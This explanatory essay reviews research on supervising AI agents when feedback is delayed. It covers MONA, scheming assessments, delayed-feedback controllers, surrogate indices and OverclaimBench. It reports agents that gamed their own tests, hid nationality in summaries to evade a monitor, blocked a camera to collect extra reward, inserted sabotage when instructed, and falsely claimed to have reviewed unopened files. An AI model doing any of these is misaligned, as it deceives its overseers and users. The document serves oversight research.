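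A chatbot trained with hindsight can still deceive customers in a less obvious way. In another example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but the chatbot mentioned only A. The customer bought A and its racks were adjustable, so they had no apparent reason to complain. The study's formula values the purchase at 0.81 instead of 1, but the customer would have needed to know about B to rate the conversation correctly. The researchers also trained chatbots with *oracle hindsight*, in which the evaluator receives the full information, but few real customers have that information.

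### Plans spread over several steps

*MONA*, a 2025 DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, deals with systems that influence the outcome itself. It distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps, none of which would have been enough without the others. An agent might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have recorded.

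Training on final outcomes can find strategies that nobody would think of. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a move that leads to a win is a good move. If the reward may be faulty, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands could be brilliant or could be exploiting the fault, and the supervisor may have no way to tell which.

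Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected sum of later rewards

The second term is what teaches an agent to prepare for future rewards. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA) removes it and maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the evaluator's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, but each step has to look worthwhile to the evaluator in advance. The evaluator may ask the agent for an explanation or spend weeks studying the likely consequences, as long as the approval doesn't depend on what the action led to.

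Farquhar and colleagues formalise the difference with *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. This requires a path in a causal diagram from the agent's action, through the quantity, to a reward that training counts. An ordinary agent has such paths through every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent's paths go no further than the next situation, the immediate reward and the approval. MONA therefore removes the incentive to set up future rewards but leaves an incentive to influence the evaluator's opinion of the current step.

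Two further results limit how much this must reduce performance. If the approval equals the future value under the best possible policy, MONA produces an equally good policy. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, MONA produces a policy at least as good as the expert's. MONA can therefore do better than imitating the expert, although real evaluators' forecasts won't be exact.

### An agent that sets its own exam

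In one experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct but wasn't told to reward tests that covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The setup represents a job in which the supervisor can't check the result and needs the system's help to define success.

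Suppose the agent can write thorough tests, which the rater scores at 0.9, or trivial ones, which it scores at 0.8. In the experiment, the test-writing score had a weight of 0.1. If the agent's program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones, the rewards are as follows.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
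| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because it trains the first step on the total reward. MONA trains that step only on the reward for the tests, so it favours the thorough ones.

The real agents behaved much like this in ten runs with each method. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent given a sorting problem wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged, which took less code than sorting it and passed all ten tests. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Overall, MONA earned less reward in training but did better on the researchers' hidden tests. Both methods used the same ratings, so MONA's advantage didn't come from better supervision.

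The result depends on the rater preferring good tests at least slightly. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) put this objection to Lindner, one of the MONA researchers. If trivial and thorough tests had received the same score, MONA training would not have favoured either, and the agent might have written trivial ones because they are easier. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured more comprehensive tests without being told to, and that a human evaluator would too. He also thought the untrained model's habits would make trivial tests unlikely. The researchers didn't run the experiment with a rater that judged only correctness. With MONA, the evaluator therefore doesn't need to recognise the plan behind a bad first step, but does need to rate that step slightly below the alternatives, unless the agent is already unlikely to try it.

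The researchers also had to tell Gemini that it was a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much. This prompt may have affected which strategies the agent tried.

### Hidden nationality and a blocked camera

In a second experiment, an agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The agent received 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignored nationality could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1. The supervisor wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary.

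The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For one applicant, who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it presented her finances favourably when the application described her as Welsh but warned that she had very little left over when it described her as English. Changing the nationality on applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent's score, which was about 0.4.

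In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so the agent found the hidden signal first.

The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares and receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. It should deliver only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can deliver both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the original researchers' released data and adds a version in which a trained model provides the approval.

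| Training | Blocked the camera and delivered both boxes | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the result in the middle row depends on an excellent forecaster. When the DeepMind researchers added noise to the forecasts, the agent often failed at the task. It did better when they let it optimise over several steps, but with too many steps it used the camera trick again. More steps were safe when blocking the camera required more boxes. A supervisor who doesn't know what trick an agent might find can't calculate how many steps are safe. A longer horizon can also lower the return. In one small example in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and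 an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

The researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the trick. This supports the explanation based on incentives, because the agent was already using the trick, so its later good behaviour can't be due to a failure to discover it.

### When approval depends on outcomes

In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers kept the myopic training but calculated the approval differently. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which they did not train, and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the separate copy responded to it. Myopic training doesn't help if the approval is itself based on the later reward.

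Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The evaluator predicts whether the action would help if the evaluator finished the job.
2. The evaluator predicts how useful the action is, assuming that the agent continues.
3. The evaluator asks a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The evaluator finishes the job in a simulation and looks at the result.
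5. The agent finishes the job in a simulation.
6. The agent finishes the job in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Even the third option can reward hidden strategies. Traders in a prediction market might notice the signal in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward without telling the evaluator why.

Hindsight simulation resembles the fourth option, with a simulated customer acting on the chatbot's advice. Farquhar and colleagues present their loan result as a concrete example of hindsight feedback failing, and recommend using foresight and dealing with flattery by other means. But the two experiments measured different kinds of outcome. The customer wants to know the television's resolution, so learning it makes the rating more accurate. The loan experiment rewarded decisions that the supervisor considered unfair, and an evaluator who saw more of those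 outcomes would only have become more confident in the wrong ratings. The loan result is therefore evidence against hindsight when the outcome measure is faulty, but it is little evidence about cases where the measure is sound.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA usually earns less measured reward, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises that reward and MONA doesn't. So a developer who can't see the hidden tests would probably choose the wrong agent. MONA also gives up strategies like AlphaGo's move, which are good for reasons no evaluator can see beforehand. MONA's inventors argue that this is worth it for systems far more capable than people, where a harmful strategy could do great damage.

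Forecasts can also go wrong in a single step. Filan's interview discusses an objection Richard Ngo raised in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and an evaluator reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves, expecting it to sell well. The evaluator may not realise that the book will turn into propaganda for AI. Training then rewards the paragraph as part of a harmful plan, even though training ignores later rewards. The control-incentive theorem does not rule this out, since the agent may still influence the approval.

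In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah base their case partly on single steps being easier to evaluate and usually less dangerous. An agent has fewer ways to mislead someone in one step, and the supervisor can choose steps small enough to limit the harm. In the programming experiment, some agents used a single-step hack, writing programs that contained the expected answer to each test. The length penalty was enough to cancel any gain in reward from this hack.

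A reader of the post objected that an agent using a computer would learn to impress its judges and fail to get anything done. Shah replied that an evaluator who mistakenly approves a click on a restaurant's menu can approve going back at the next step, which makes the agent inefficient but not useless. He would also let the evaluator see the immediate result of each click. This allows a little hindsight but is probably safe, because the agent has little opportunity to prepare a deception within one click.

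In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. Shah wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet. By September 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* described AI agents as often cheating, sometimes despite instructions not to. Its examples include programs with the answers to particular tests written into them. MONA doesn't prevent this kind of hack, so the rise in cheating doesn't by itself make the method more useful.

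It is also unclear whether MONA works with realistic forecasts. Heath's learned approval avoided the camera trick, but the agent delivered one box as intended in only 11.9% of cases. The best run trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath acknowledges, an agent this poor at the task has little chance to cheat. The approval was calculated by predicting how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and subtracting how likely it was to belong to a hack. Someone therefore had to know what hacking looked like before training, and one of MONA's main attractions is that it shouldn't require this knowledge.

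### Choosing between them

Hindsight simulation changes what evaluators know when they rate an action, while MONA limits which rewards can affect an action and therefore has to restrict what evaluators know. Which one suits a job depends on whether the system can influence the forecast, whether it can influence the measured outcome, and how many steps lie between its action and that outcome.

| Job | Influence on the forecast | Influence on the measured outcome | Steps in between | Better basis for ratings |
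|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a television | Strong, because the buyer relies on its description | None over the resolution | One purchase | Outcome |
| Booking a flight | Strong, because the user sees only its messages | Little, if the airline's records count | Few | Outcome |
| Writing a program and the tests for it | Some, through its explanations | Strong, because it writes the tests | Two | Forecast, unless independent tests exist |
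| Running a business for months | Some, through its plans | Strong, if it also keeps the accounts | Hundreds | Forecasts of small steps |

Waiting is attractive in the first two rows because the system has no control over the check. The supervisor can often create such a check. If someone other than the system writes the tests, the third job becomes more like the first, and outcome ratings become much safer.

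The last row is harder because an agent has many chances over hundreds of steps to set up a misleading outcome, but an evaluator's forecast of how each small decision will affect the business may be little better than a guess. A supervisor could use forecasts to train the agent and real outcomes to check the forecasters, but the two are difficult to keep separate. If evaluators learn to approve of whatever preceded good results, their approval gradually comes to depend on outcomes, and the agent may again benefit from manipulating those outcomes. Statistical estimates of late outcomes from early measurements raise a similar problem if the agent can influence the measurements.

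If the system can influence both the forecast and the outcome, changing when the supervisor rates it isn't enough. The supervisor needs to get independent evidence, have the system work in smaller steps, or give it a job with less at stake.

### Outcomes that nobody can safely wait for

Some outcomes are too dangerous to use as feedback. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin calls the tasks that lead to such outcomes "unsafe to verify". Feedback often involves a trade-off between directness and safety. A drug trial gives direct evidence of whether a drug works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. A test in a petri dish is safer but may not predict what happens in a patient.

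Griffin argues that the trade-off is easier for research that makes AI more capable than for research that makes it safe. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can reward it for profits in a simulated trading account, then for profits in a real one, then for the value of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but even if the company fails, its owners can try again. Collecting this feedback isn't dangerous, though the resulting AI could be. For safety research, the most direct test of whether a method controls a highly capable AI is to deploy the AI and see whether a catastrophe follows, but if one did, nobody could use that result to correct the method.

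*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving from the same institute, applies the problem to a plan for using AI agents to make their successors safe. Each generation of agents would help people produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The paper assumes the agents doing the research aren't scheming, and argues that they could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

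Safety researchers have to work with substitutes for the outcome, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what these imply about a stronger system. Experts may be systematically wrong about such questions. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Later results eventually expose mistakes like this in most sciences, but in safety research the result that exposes one might be the catastrophe researchers were trying to prevent.

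Combining the evidence into a single estimate is also difficult, because studies can share errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming system. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes them all fail. The chance that all ten miss the system rises to about 10%, a hundred times as high, even if every study reports its own uncertainty correctly. Using AI agents as researchers may make this worse, because agents with the same parameters and training data are likely to make similar mistakes, and they can produce more studies than people can compare.

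AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. The paper gives the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could work out what the researchers are looking for. Some correct solutions may even involve arguments that people can't follow, so a reviewer couldn't distinguish them from incorrect ones.

The paper cites developers' tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models produce faulty work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29%. The tests show that models will fake success under some conditions, but they don't measure how many errors escape review, because the testers knew that any reported success had to be false.

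Hindsight and foresight are both hard to use here. Waiting for the outcome is too dangerous, and simulating it would depend on the same disputed understanding of how advanced systems behave. Approval in advance would carry the reviewers' errors into the feedback. The paper describes two remaining options. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good work carries over to other tasks, or they could divide hard tasks into parts that people can judge. The first option requires a prediction about behaviour that nobody can test directly, and the second still requires a way to combine the parts.

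One reader of Griffin's note suggested asking different experts to verify different parts of a safety argument, such as its mathematics and its software, but wouldn't rely on the result if the whole world were at risk. That caution seems right, since all of the experts could miss a false assumption shared by several parts.

Another reader found it reassuring that AI progress, though rapid, has been continuous, with small gaps between successive models. If that continues, experience with each model provides relatively direct evidence about the next, slightly more capable one. This is probably the best answer to the argument, and the plan in the May 2026 paper also relies on small gaps. This answer works if dangerous behaviour appears gradually and in mild forms first, but not if a system behaves well until it is capable enough to succeed at something worse. Griffin lists the degree of continuity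 between models among the disagreements that could decide the question.

The same reader pointed out that people also find it hard to do safety research without a measurable goal. This matters for deciding how much of the work to hand over to AI, and the May 2026 paper acknowledges that human research also contains undetected errors. But having people do the research wouldn't provide the missing test, because nobody can safely check a human-written assessment by releasing a dangerous system either.

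## How can a system be kept in check while reports are still due?

Waiting for most outcomes is safe enough, but the system usually keeps working in the meantime. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, 1% of them fail, and each failure is reported 30 days later. The agent will have caused about 150 failures before the supervisor hears of the first. Even if the supervisor switches it off that day, reports of the others will keep coming in for another month.

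A supervisor who can't shorten the delay can slow the agent down. At 50 actions a day, the same agent would cause about 15 failures in its first month. The supervisor would also learn more slowly, since a tenth as many actions produce a tenth as many reports.

### How much does silence prove?

While reports are still due, the absence of a complaint doesn't show that an action succeeded. Suppose 5% of outcomes are bad, and people report 40% of the bad ones within a month. Of 10,000 actions, 500 turn out badly, and the supervisor hears about 200 of them in that month. The other 300 are among the 9,800 actions without a report, so a month without a report lowers the chance that an action went wrong only from 5% to 3.1%.

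Training that counts an action as a success when no failure has been reported also favours methods whose failures surface slowly. For example, an agent might have two ways to do a job. The careful way fails 5% of the time, and 40% of its failures surface within a month. The careless way fails 8% of the time, and 10% of its failures surface within a month. After a month, the reported failure rates are 2% for the careful way and 0.8% for the careless one. The supervisor can recover the true rates by dividing each method's reported rate by the share of its failures that normally surface within a month. To estimate those shares, the supervisor needs older actions of the same kind, whose failures have had time to appear, and audits to find failures that nobody would report.

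An agent's own actions can also cause feedback to be missing. In the simulated wholesale businesses of *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, sales records omit purchases that shoppers would have made if the shelves had been full, so an agent that buys too little stock can read its own records as evidence of low demand.

### Adjusting caution as reports arrive

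Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose letting the reports set how cautious an agent is. At each step, the agent lists several possible actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score each option. The penalty Δ for an action adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the fallback. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

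usefulness − λΔ

where λ is the level of caution. When a report arrives, a simple controller changes λ to

λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss (1 for a bad outcome, 0 for a good one), α is the rate of bad outcomes the supervisor will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5%, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.95η and a good one lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 good outcomes cancel one bad one. If more than one outcome in 20 is bad, caution keeps rising, and once it is high enough the agent always chooses the fallback.

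Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss that holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If every report arrives within D rounds, the average over rounds 0 to t is at most

α + (K + D + 1) / (t + 1)

The starting term K is the distance, in steps of size η, between the initial caution and the level at which the agent always chooses the fallback. With K = 20 and a delay of D = 200 rounds, the rate of bad outcomes after 1,000 rounds can exceed the target by at most 221/1,001, or about 0.22. Without delay, the limit would be 21/1,001, or about 0.02. A supervisor with a target of 5% would thus be guaranteed at most 27% bad outcomes instead of 7%, and would need about 10,500 rounds to reduce the excess to 0.02. In the worst case, every action taken while reports are pending goes wrong, so a delay of 200 rounds can add 200 failures.

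The supervisor can avoid the excess by starting much more cautiously. If the initial λ is 201 steps above the level at which the agent always chooses the fallback, K is −201 and the excess disappears. But with a target of 5%, the agent would then choose only the fallback for about the first 4,000 rounds.

In one experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security hole in the most thorough solution. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, each seeing the proposed change and four random files from the project. With a 5% target, the system chose a sabotaged solution in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always taking the fallback, a minimal solution that was never sabotaged, solved 12.0%. With no oversight, the system solved 29.0% but chose a sabotaged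 solution in 55.0% of cases. Some of the solutions counted in that 29.0% contained a security hole, so the real loss from caution was smaller than the drop from 29.0% to 14.3%.

The controller in this experiment received immediate feedback on whether it had chosen a sabotaged solution, so the experiment doesn't test the result for delayed reports. That result assumes that a harmless fallback always exists, that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that every loss is eventually reported. If only 40% of failures are ever reported and the controller counts the rest as successes, it can keep the reported failure rate at 5% while the true rate is 12.5%.

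Controlling an average doesn't protect against irreversible harm either. Losing a customer database once in 1,000 rounds adds only 0.001 to the average loss, and the controller becomes more cautious only after the database is gone. Overman and Bayati say their method isn't well suited to rare catastrophes and recommend also monitoring individual actions.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

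The controller waits for real outcomes, but a supervisor can sometimes estimate them from early signals. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size to judge a drug before they know whether it prolongs life. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several such signals, called *surrogates*, into one prediction of the late outcome.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its coding agent will cause fewer failures over a year. It first uses changes made over a year ago to estimate how well signals from the first week predict later failures. Say each urgent repair predicts 0.3 more failures and each reviewer complaint predicts 0.1 more. The company then gives the new version to randomly chosen teams for a week. If those teams report 10 fewer urgent repairs and 5 more complaints per 100 changes than the other teams, the company can expect 2.5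 fewer failures per 100 changes (−10 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = −2.5).

In general, the *surrogate index* μ(s) is the average late outcome in the old data among cases with early signals s. The estimated effect of the new version is

average of μ(s) with the new version − average of μ(s) with the old version

This requires a fair comparison between the teams and two assumptions. The first, *surrogacy*, is that once the company knows a change's early signals, knowing which version wrote it doesn't help predict late failures any further. This is false if the new version writes code that works well for a week but is hard to maintain. The second, *comparability*, is that the same early signals predict the same late outcomes in the old data and in the new test. The company can't test either assumption with these two sets of data and has to wait for some of the late outcomes.

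*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can fail even when the early signals capture all of the new version's effects. Being careful may give a team both fewer urgent repairs in the first week and fewer failures later. The old data would then exaggerate how many failures the company can prevent by reducing urgent repairs.

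Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that had followed participants for 36 quarters. They hid the late results for one location, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Over the full nine years, the programme raised Riverside's average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Long-term effect predicted by the index |
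|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index estimated the programme's benefit almost exactly, while assuming that the early effect would last would have overestimated it by more than 80%. But after one quarter the index was far too low, and its standard error of 0.3 points made the wrong answer look precise. The researchers know that six quarters were enough because they had the full nine years to compare with. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies, so that later studies don't have to wait as long.

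Technology companies have more experience with this problem because they run thousands of short experiments a year to make decisions about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most thought an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

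The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. When Facebook removed several quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies may also have too little evidence about harmful changes because they usually stop experiments that start badly. A proxy may therefore have passed many tests but few of those that matter most for safety.

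### When the system optimises the proxy

A proxy can work well for judging changes that people made for other reasons, but fail once a system tries to raise the proxy itself. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. Clickbait draws clicks from people who aren't interested in the product. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a company finds that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60.

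In both examples, the new policy breaks the comparability assumption. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because it searches for any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that was rare in the old data. This happened in the simulated wholesale businesses when agents were trained on daily measures of how well they restocked individual products. The daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell, because the measures did not include delivery fees, the age of the stock or the cash that all the items shared.

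Using several signals reduces the problem, because clickbait is less likely to raise both clicks and time spent on the seller's website. Optimising a prediction of the late outcome instead of an early result also helps. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the real effect on 18-month revenue. Optimising directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

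A proxy is safer when used to choose what to test. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that scores new versions of an AI assistant on 4,832 fixed examples before any user sees them. The researchers froze the system, then compared its predictions with 113 results from eight later experiments. The system never predicted an increase in user engagement when engagement clearly fell, or a decrease when it clearly rose. The raw score it was built on made this kind of error 31 times. Meta uses the predictions to decide which versions to test in experiments, and still relies on experiments to decide what to release.

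The late outcome in that study was engagement over seven days, which isn't necessarily what a supervisor should care about. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when people ask AI for advice about their lives, the important outcomes, such as regret or progress towards a goal, are hard to observe, so developers train on engagement or approval instead. Predicting engagement accurately doesn't solve that problem.

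For training, the supervisor needs to keep collecting late outcomes to see whether the early signals still predict them, because each large change to the policy can make earlier checks obsolete. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces well-run long-term experiments, though even a few such experiments can expose a bad proxy.

### Stopping an irreversible action

If nobody can undo an action, the supervisor's last chance to prevent harm is just before the agent takes it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well AI models use that chance. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and adjusted stock. Before each such action, the supervisor, a second model, saw the work so far and could let the action go ahead or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run, and it didn't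 know whether the run would fail.

The researchers measured the effect of each intervention by replaying the run. They restored the exact situation, made the replacement and let the original agent continue from there five times. They then did the same with the agent's own action and compared the success rates. The runs included 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat and 25 successes. The net score averages the change in success over all 87 runs and subtracts 5 points for each intervention.

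| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Rise in success on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
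| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, so their main difficulty was choosing an action that would fix the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol's results show that this is different from explaining a failure. When it read the same failed runs afterwards and could change one action anywhere in them, it raised the success rate by 45.2 points. As a live supervisor, it often intervened early and made the agent read another document or order, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

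The net scores depend heavily on the failure rate, which was 71%. If only 1% of runs failed and the rates in the table stayed the same, Gemini would gain about 0.46 points per run by preventing failures and lose about 0.44 for intervening. The false-alarm rates are also very uncertain because only 25 runs succeeded. False alarms did almost no damage in this shop, but they would take up people's time if every intervention needed a human decision. The agents' mistakes were unintentional, so the results don't show how well a supervisor would catch an agent trying to evade it.

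### When only the agent knows the danger

A supervisor can also make the wrong decision because the agent knows something the supervisor doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the move will probably bring down the stack. The human supervisor can't see the readings and thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard.

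By the supervisor's own standard, the move is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Its expected value is therefore

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

Since this is above zero, the supervisor would let the robot continue even if it asked for a review. Asking would subtract 100 for lost time, and the robot doesn't expect it to change the supervisor's decision, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls. The supervisor would intervene only if they thought a hazard was more than about 34% likely.

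The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The supervisor can then infer from a question that the move is worth −840, and stops it. The robot doesn't know how much the supervisor dislikes accidents, and Tong assumes a 50% chance that the supervisor has the values in this example. Even so, asking whenever there is a hazard improves the average result by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Over repeated rounds, the supervisor can also learn about the hazard from accidents or the robot's questions, but the first stack may already have fallen by then.

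A supervisor could set a rule that a request for review stops the action until someone finds a good reason to continue. But Tong's model assumes that the robot and the supervisor share a goal. A robot rewarded for each item it delivered would have a reason not to request review, and the rule wouldn't change that.

### Agents that notice a problem and carry on

An agent that recognised the delayed effects of its own decisions could correct some mistakes before any report reached the supervisor. The wholesale simulation tests this by having agents buy fresh produce for 90 days. If a restaurant receives less than it ordered, its orders shrink over the following weeks. The agent can prevent this by paying for emergency supplies, which cost about two and a half times the wholesale price.

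Only three of the 16 models tested earned more on average than a simple, fixed buying rule. For nine models, the researchers also compared the agents' notes and reasoning with their decisions. In 21.4% of the 323 quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away, the agent wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the drop in orders. It both wrote this and extended protection to all six restaurant and catering customers within three days in only 3.7% of those 323 quarters. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but never acted in time. The 3.7% figure somewhat understates the agents' competence because it leaves out agents that protected every customer from the start.

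The researchers then trained Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, on the continuations from replayed mornings. A continuation earned a reward if it ended the quarter with more profit than the original run, so the model learned from the late outcome instead of a daily proxy. On a business not used in training, the trained model withdrew customer protection 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 before training. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12.

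The model's average result improved by $1,489 per quarter, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could be chance. The model also still lost money. Keeping its promises to customers had revealed that it held too little stock. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency supplies, often when cheaper wholesale offers were available.

The agents' notes might still be useful to a supervisor. In 57 of the 323 quarters, an agent wrote down why its customers were leaving but did not protect all of them in time. A supervisor who read those notes could have stepped in without waiting for the quarter's results.

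## How accurate are AI agents' reports on their own work?

Most supervisors see the short summary an agent writes when it finishes a job instead of its much longer working notes. A summary can mislead by including a false statement, such as that the agent read a file it never opened, or by leaving out something the reader needed to know. Anyone with the agent's record can check a statement against it. Omissions are harder to measure because someone first has to decide what the summary should have contained.

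### Claiming to have read unopened files

In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Claude Code to check and fix 80 files one by one. It replied that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, the test used in their file-review study, to measure how often this happens. It has five jobs, each ending in a one-page brief.

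| Job | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a billing service's security | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review the security of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm's automatic response is switched off |
| Decide whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks authorisation only for the first account |
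| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Plan a software team's next few weeks | 519 | 3 | A backup reports success while failing |

Twelve models did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three jobs involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The prompts included a request for each agent to explain the scope of its review, and did not pressure it to exaggerate.

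The researchers used the record of tool calls to see what each agent had read. They counted a file as opened if the agent, or a subagent working for it, saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. This rule is generous, since an agent could pass by reading one such line from each file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the final report with the list of unopened files. It judged every incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict each time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or only failed to mention the unopened files.

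Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, either because it falsely claimed a complete review (52.8%) or because it did not mention the gap (27.5%). In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Other reports were honest, such as one in which Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

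| Model | Runs with unopened files | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
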